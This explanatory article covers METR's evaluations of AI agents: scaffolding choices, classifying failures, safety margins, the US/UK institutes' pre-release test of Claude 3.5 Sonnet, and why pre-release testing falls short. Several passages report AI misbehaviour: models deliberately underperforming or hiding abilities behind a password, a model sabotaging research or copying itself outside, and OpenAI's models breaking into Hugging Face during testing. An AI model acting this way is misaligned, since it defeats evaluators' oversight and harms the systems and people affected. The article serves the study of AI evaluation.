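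For o1, METR used a loop in which an advisor suggests what to do next, an actor proposes commands, and a rater chooses among them. Kwa and colleagues list o1's scaffold as Triframe, which has the same three stages, and o1-preview's as Duet. They chose different scaffolds for these two models because both seemed to struggle with using tools, responding to feedback and generally acting as agents.

For RE-Bench, METR's DeepSeek-V3 evaluation used the AIDE scaffold for DeepSeek-V3, because AIDE had done better than Triframe in early runs, and a variant of the Flock scaffold for the Claude models. Each attempt was two hours long for o1 and 30 minutes for DeepSeek-V3. METR also did less tuning of DeepSeek-V3 on RE-Bench, because it had no separate practice tasks for that benchmark and improvements made on its general practice tasks didn't carry over well.

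### How much the scaffold mattered

The clearest example is o1, which first scored slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) in METR's January 2025 report. After METR tailored the agent to o1, the model's score roughly doubled, to about two hours, putting it ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New).

The gap between the two models was smaller in Kwa and colleagues' later measurements. The tasks and scoring had changed, and METR's first tests had used an earlier checkpoint of o1, so the two comparisons don't isolate the scaffold's effect. In both, o1 with a suitable scaffold was the stronger agent.

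DeepSeek-V3 was also sensitive to its setup. The Modular setup worked well for most leading models, but with it DeepSeek-V3 tended to behave like a chatbot and sometimes repeated the same failed action many times. It improved significantly when METR switched it to Triframe. METR's finding that DeepSeek-V3 was on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) therefore depends on that switch.

Six days before the October report, Barnes described the same pattern in *METR Updates & Research Directions*. She said that a small amount of tailoring could make a very big difference, but that the gain varied a lot between models. Some already behaved sensibly, while others expected a different format or were "otherwise recalcitrant".

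More elaborate software does not always help. In a February note, METR (2026) compared its default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. Neither seemed to outperform METR's scaffolds when METR measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. This is some evidence that METR's ordinary setup wasn't far behind what customers could use, at least for those two models.

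### Failures that a better setup might remove

To decide which failures to attribute to the model, METR (2024) sorted them into three types in its elicitation guidelines and recommended a different treatment for each.

| Type of failure | Example | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent submits without checking its answer, despite having plenty of budget left | Correct it, even during the final test |
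| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on practice tasks, then accept any failures that remain in the final test |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Either correct it during the final test or fix it on practice tasks and accept what remains |

A spurious failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability, and a small amount of training, a scaffold change or a bug fix can remove it. The fix must also work on nearly all tasks. A reminder to check the answer before submitting would qualify, but a hint about the conversion rules in munge_data would not, because it helps with only one task.

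Evaluators can correct a spurious failure in the final test by fixing the cause and rerunning the task, by repairing the mistake and letting the agent continue, or by counting the run as a success. The resulting score estimates what the model could do after modest improvements. METR acknowledges in its autonomy evals guide that evaluators will overestimate the model if they treat a real failure as spurious, and underestimate it if they miss an easily fixable weakness.

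METR also published the classification before running a full evaluation with it or confirming that the three types behave differently in practice. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and suggested that a third party read the transcripts to check how evaluators had classified each failure. Barnes said in AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that this made METR's work more like a protocol than an ordinary benchmark, which is usually just a data set.

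Kwa and colleagues reviewed 32 failed runs by o1 and found that 16 ended because the model abandoned the task too early. In 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4, the most common problem was repeating actions that had already failed, which happened in 12. METR's guidelines treat giving up with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure, so as many as half of o1's failures in this sample might count as spurious.

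Not all the failures METR called spurious were easy to fix. A review of OpenAI's o1 tests had considered what would follow if 70% of o1's observed failures were spurious. A METR staff member replied that METR's category was broad and included many problems that small changes to the scaffold probably wouldn't solve. In experiments with earlier models, about half of the failures METR called spurious were fixable with a small amount of effort.

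Even on that estimate, the effect would be large. Suppose an agent fails 60% of its runs, 70% of those failures are spurious, and evaluators can fix half of the spurious ones. Fixing those would turn 21% of all runs into successes, raising the success rate from 40% to 61%. This assumes that every repaired run succeeds, which is optimistic, since an agent that no longer gives up may still get the answer wrong.

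### Why a failure proves less than a success

If an agent completes a task without cheating or a lucky guess, the model can do that task. If the agent fails, evaluators know only that it failed with the prompts, tools and budget they gave it. They can't try every reasonable prompt, and somebody else may find one that works.

In the same discussion, the METR staff member argued that people who claim a model is incapable usually assume, without saying so, that the evaluators tried as hard as anyone will after release. In the staff member's view, that is almost never true, because the public has far more time and people to experiment. After OpenAI released o1-preview, for instance, scaffolds such as AIDE substantially improved its coding.

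The same problem explains METR's reservation about o1-preview. The model reasoned and planned well, improved substantially after a few days' work on the scaffold, and still had many potentially fixable failures. Evaluators therefore had little reason to assume that more work would not raise its score further.

One remedy is for the developer to give evaluators an advantage over ordinary users, which could mean letting them fine-tune the model or test a version without refusal training. If the model still fails a task, users with fewer options are less likely to succeed with it. The METR staff member thought that, for practical and economic reasons, evaluators rarely got a substantial advantage.

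When Barnes was asked in her talk how METR could be confident that a model wasn't below a threshold only because of weak elicitation, she answered, "Basically we can't." Her priority was to remove failures so basic that the score had nothing to do with the agent's real ability. She was less worried that a research team could raise the score by 30%. A really good idea or a lot of skilled work might improve any model, and evaluators would have to accept that. The need for such work also gives some protection, because a terrorist group that stole a model might have to fine-tune it on good human data before it became dangerous.

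For the remaining uncertainty, Barnes proposed a safety margin based on how much elicitation had improved earlier models. METR's protocol already included such a margin. Evaluators raise the measured score to allow for later improvements, then compare it with a danger threshold. To estimate the right margin, METR (2024) ran experiments on agents built from versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. METR warned that the test tasks may have suited the best GPT-4 agents too well, which would exaggerate the gains. It also thought people with access to the model's weights could likely do significantly better than it had, which would make the margin too small.

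Allowing a reasonable margin for a better setup affects some conclusions about Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) more than others. If one doubled the model's score, as tailoring roughly did for o1, the score would rise from half an hour of human work to an hour. That would reach the most cautious threshold in METR's protocol, although METR calculated the score with a different formula. It would still be far below a day of human work, the level under which Barnes felt fairly comfortable.

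A margin based on genuine failures offers less protection against a model that deliberately does badly. In its guidelines, METR suggests checking the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. METR also argues that active elicitation makes it harder for a developer to tweak a model so that it fails only the test. When METR evaluated DeepSeek-V3, it did not check whether the model could hide its abilities, and acknowledged that its tests weren't robust to this.

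### The US and UK joint test

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes faced the same difficulties when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) before its release. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published on 19 November 2024, summarizes their work. Their tests covered biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards, a wider range than METR's work on autonomy.

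For the agent tasks, the full report by US AISI and UK AISI describes a simple loop much like Modular. Staff ran preliminary tests on practice tasks, fixed problems in the prompts and environments, and then ran the full set. On US AISI's AI development tasks, an agent got an error message if it tried to submit its answer before using a third of its allowed messages. This prevents the kind of early submission that METR classed as spurious.

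The institutes tuned their agents especially for the two Sonnets. This made the institutes less likely to overlook a dangerous improvement in the new model, but may have put GPT-4o and o1-preview at a disadvantage.

The UK institute adapted just over half of its 14 families of software, AI and reasoning tasks from METR's earlier work, and took most of its figures for how long humans needed from METR's baselines. The US institute used nine public machine learning tasks and scored the agents on a scale where 0% was a simple baseline and 100% was the best known human result or the maximum possible score. Unlike METR, it did not have experts attempt the tasks under the same time limit as the agents.

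| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: average improvement on machine learning tasks | 57% | 46% | 23% |
| UK: software engineering success rate | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| UK: general reasoning success rate | 47% | 29% | 35% |

The US institute found no statistically significant difference between the old and new Sonnets on its machine learning tasks. The old Sonnet did worse than GPT-4o on general reasoning, although it ranked higher on METR's suite. One task, adapted from METR, was to build a fake Anthropic service that steals users' access keys. The old Sonnet succeeded in 50% of attempts and the new one in 20%. The sample was small, but the results show how much a ranking can depend on the choice of tasks.

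Tools also improved the new Sonnet's results in the biology tests. It scored well below human experts on most kinds of questions, but when the US institute gave it bioinformatics software, it did better than the experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences.

The institutes called their findings preliminary and warned against treating them as a judgment that the model was safe to release. They had limited time, and expected users to find ways to improve the model's performance and get around more of its safeguards. Their tests also cost much less than paying people to do the same tasks, so a larger budget might have produced better results. The UK institute did not inspect every run, so it may have counted some formatting errors or technical faults as failures by the model.

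### Testing before release is not enough

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that tests before release are probably necessary but can't ensure safety by themselves. Such tests suit products like cars, which mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, and better elicitation would not have solved this problem.

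Somebody could steal a model's weights as soon as they exist. Employees could misuse the model in secret, or the model could pursue goals of its own during training or internal use, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of this. METR recommended that companies forecast a model's abilities before training it, test it before widespread internal use, and improve their security and monitoring. It also wanted companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and strengthen whistleblower protections, though it accepted that some secrecy can help security.

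METR later moved in this direction. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each AI company as a whole, combining tests of its best models with information from the company and evidence of real-world effects. The problem had become more urgent by July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during safety testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) treated the attack as evidence that some of the most dangerous behavior can emerge during testing. Evaluators were also struggling with the pace of development, soaring computing costs and abilities that had become harder to measure.

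### Reception of the October report

Few people outside METR appear to have commented directly on the October report, and its documented uses come mainly from METR. In the discussion of o1, the METR staff member cited it as an example of the format for a coming report. METR also kept the old Sonnet as a reference point in later evaluations, such as its evaluation of DeepSeek-V3.

The upgraded model drew attention away from the old one. In *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted METR's announcement that it had tested "the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet model" before release and would soon share its report. METR published that report in January 2025.

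The sharper reactions were to METR's results for o1. In December 2024, thezvi's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* called them "rather scary" and criticized OpenAI for failing to bring out the model's abilities in the company's own tests. RE-Bench attracted separate interest, including the interview with Parikh. Neither reaction is evidence of how people received METR's findings about Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old).
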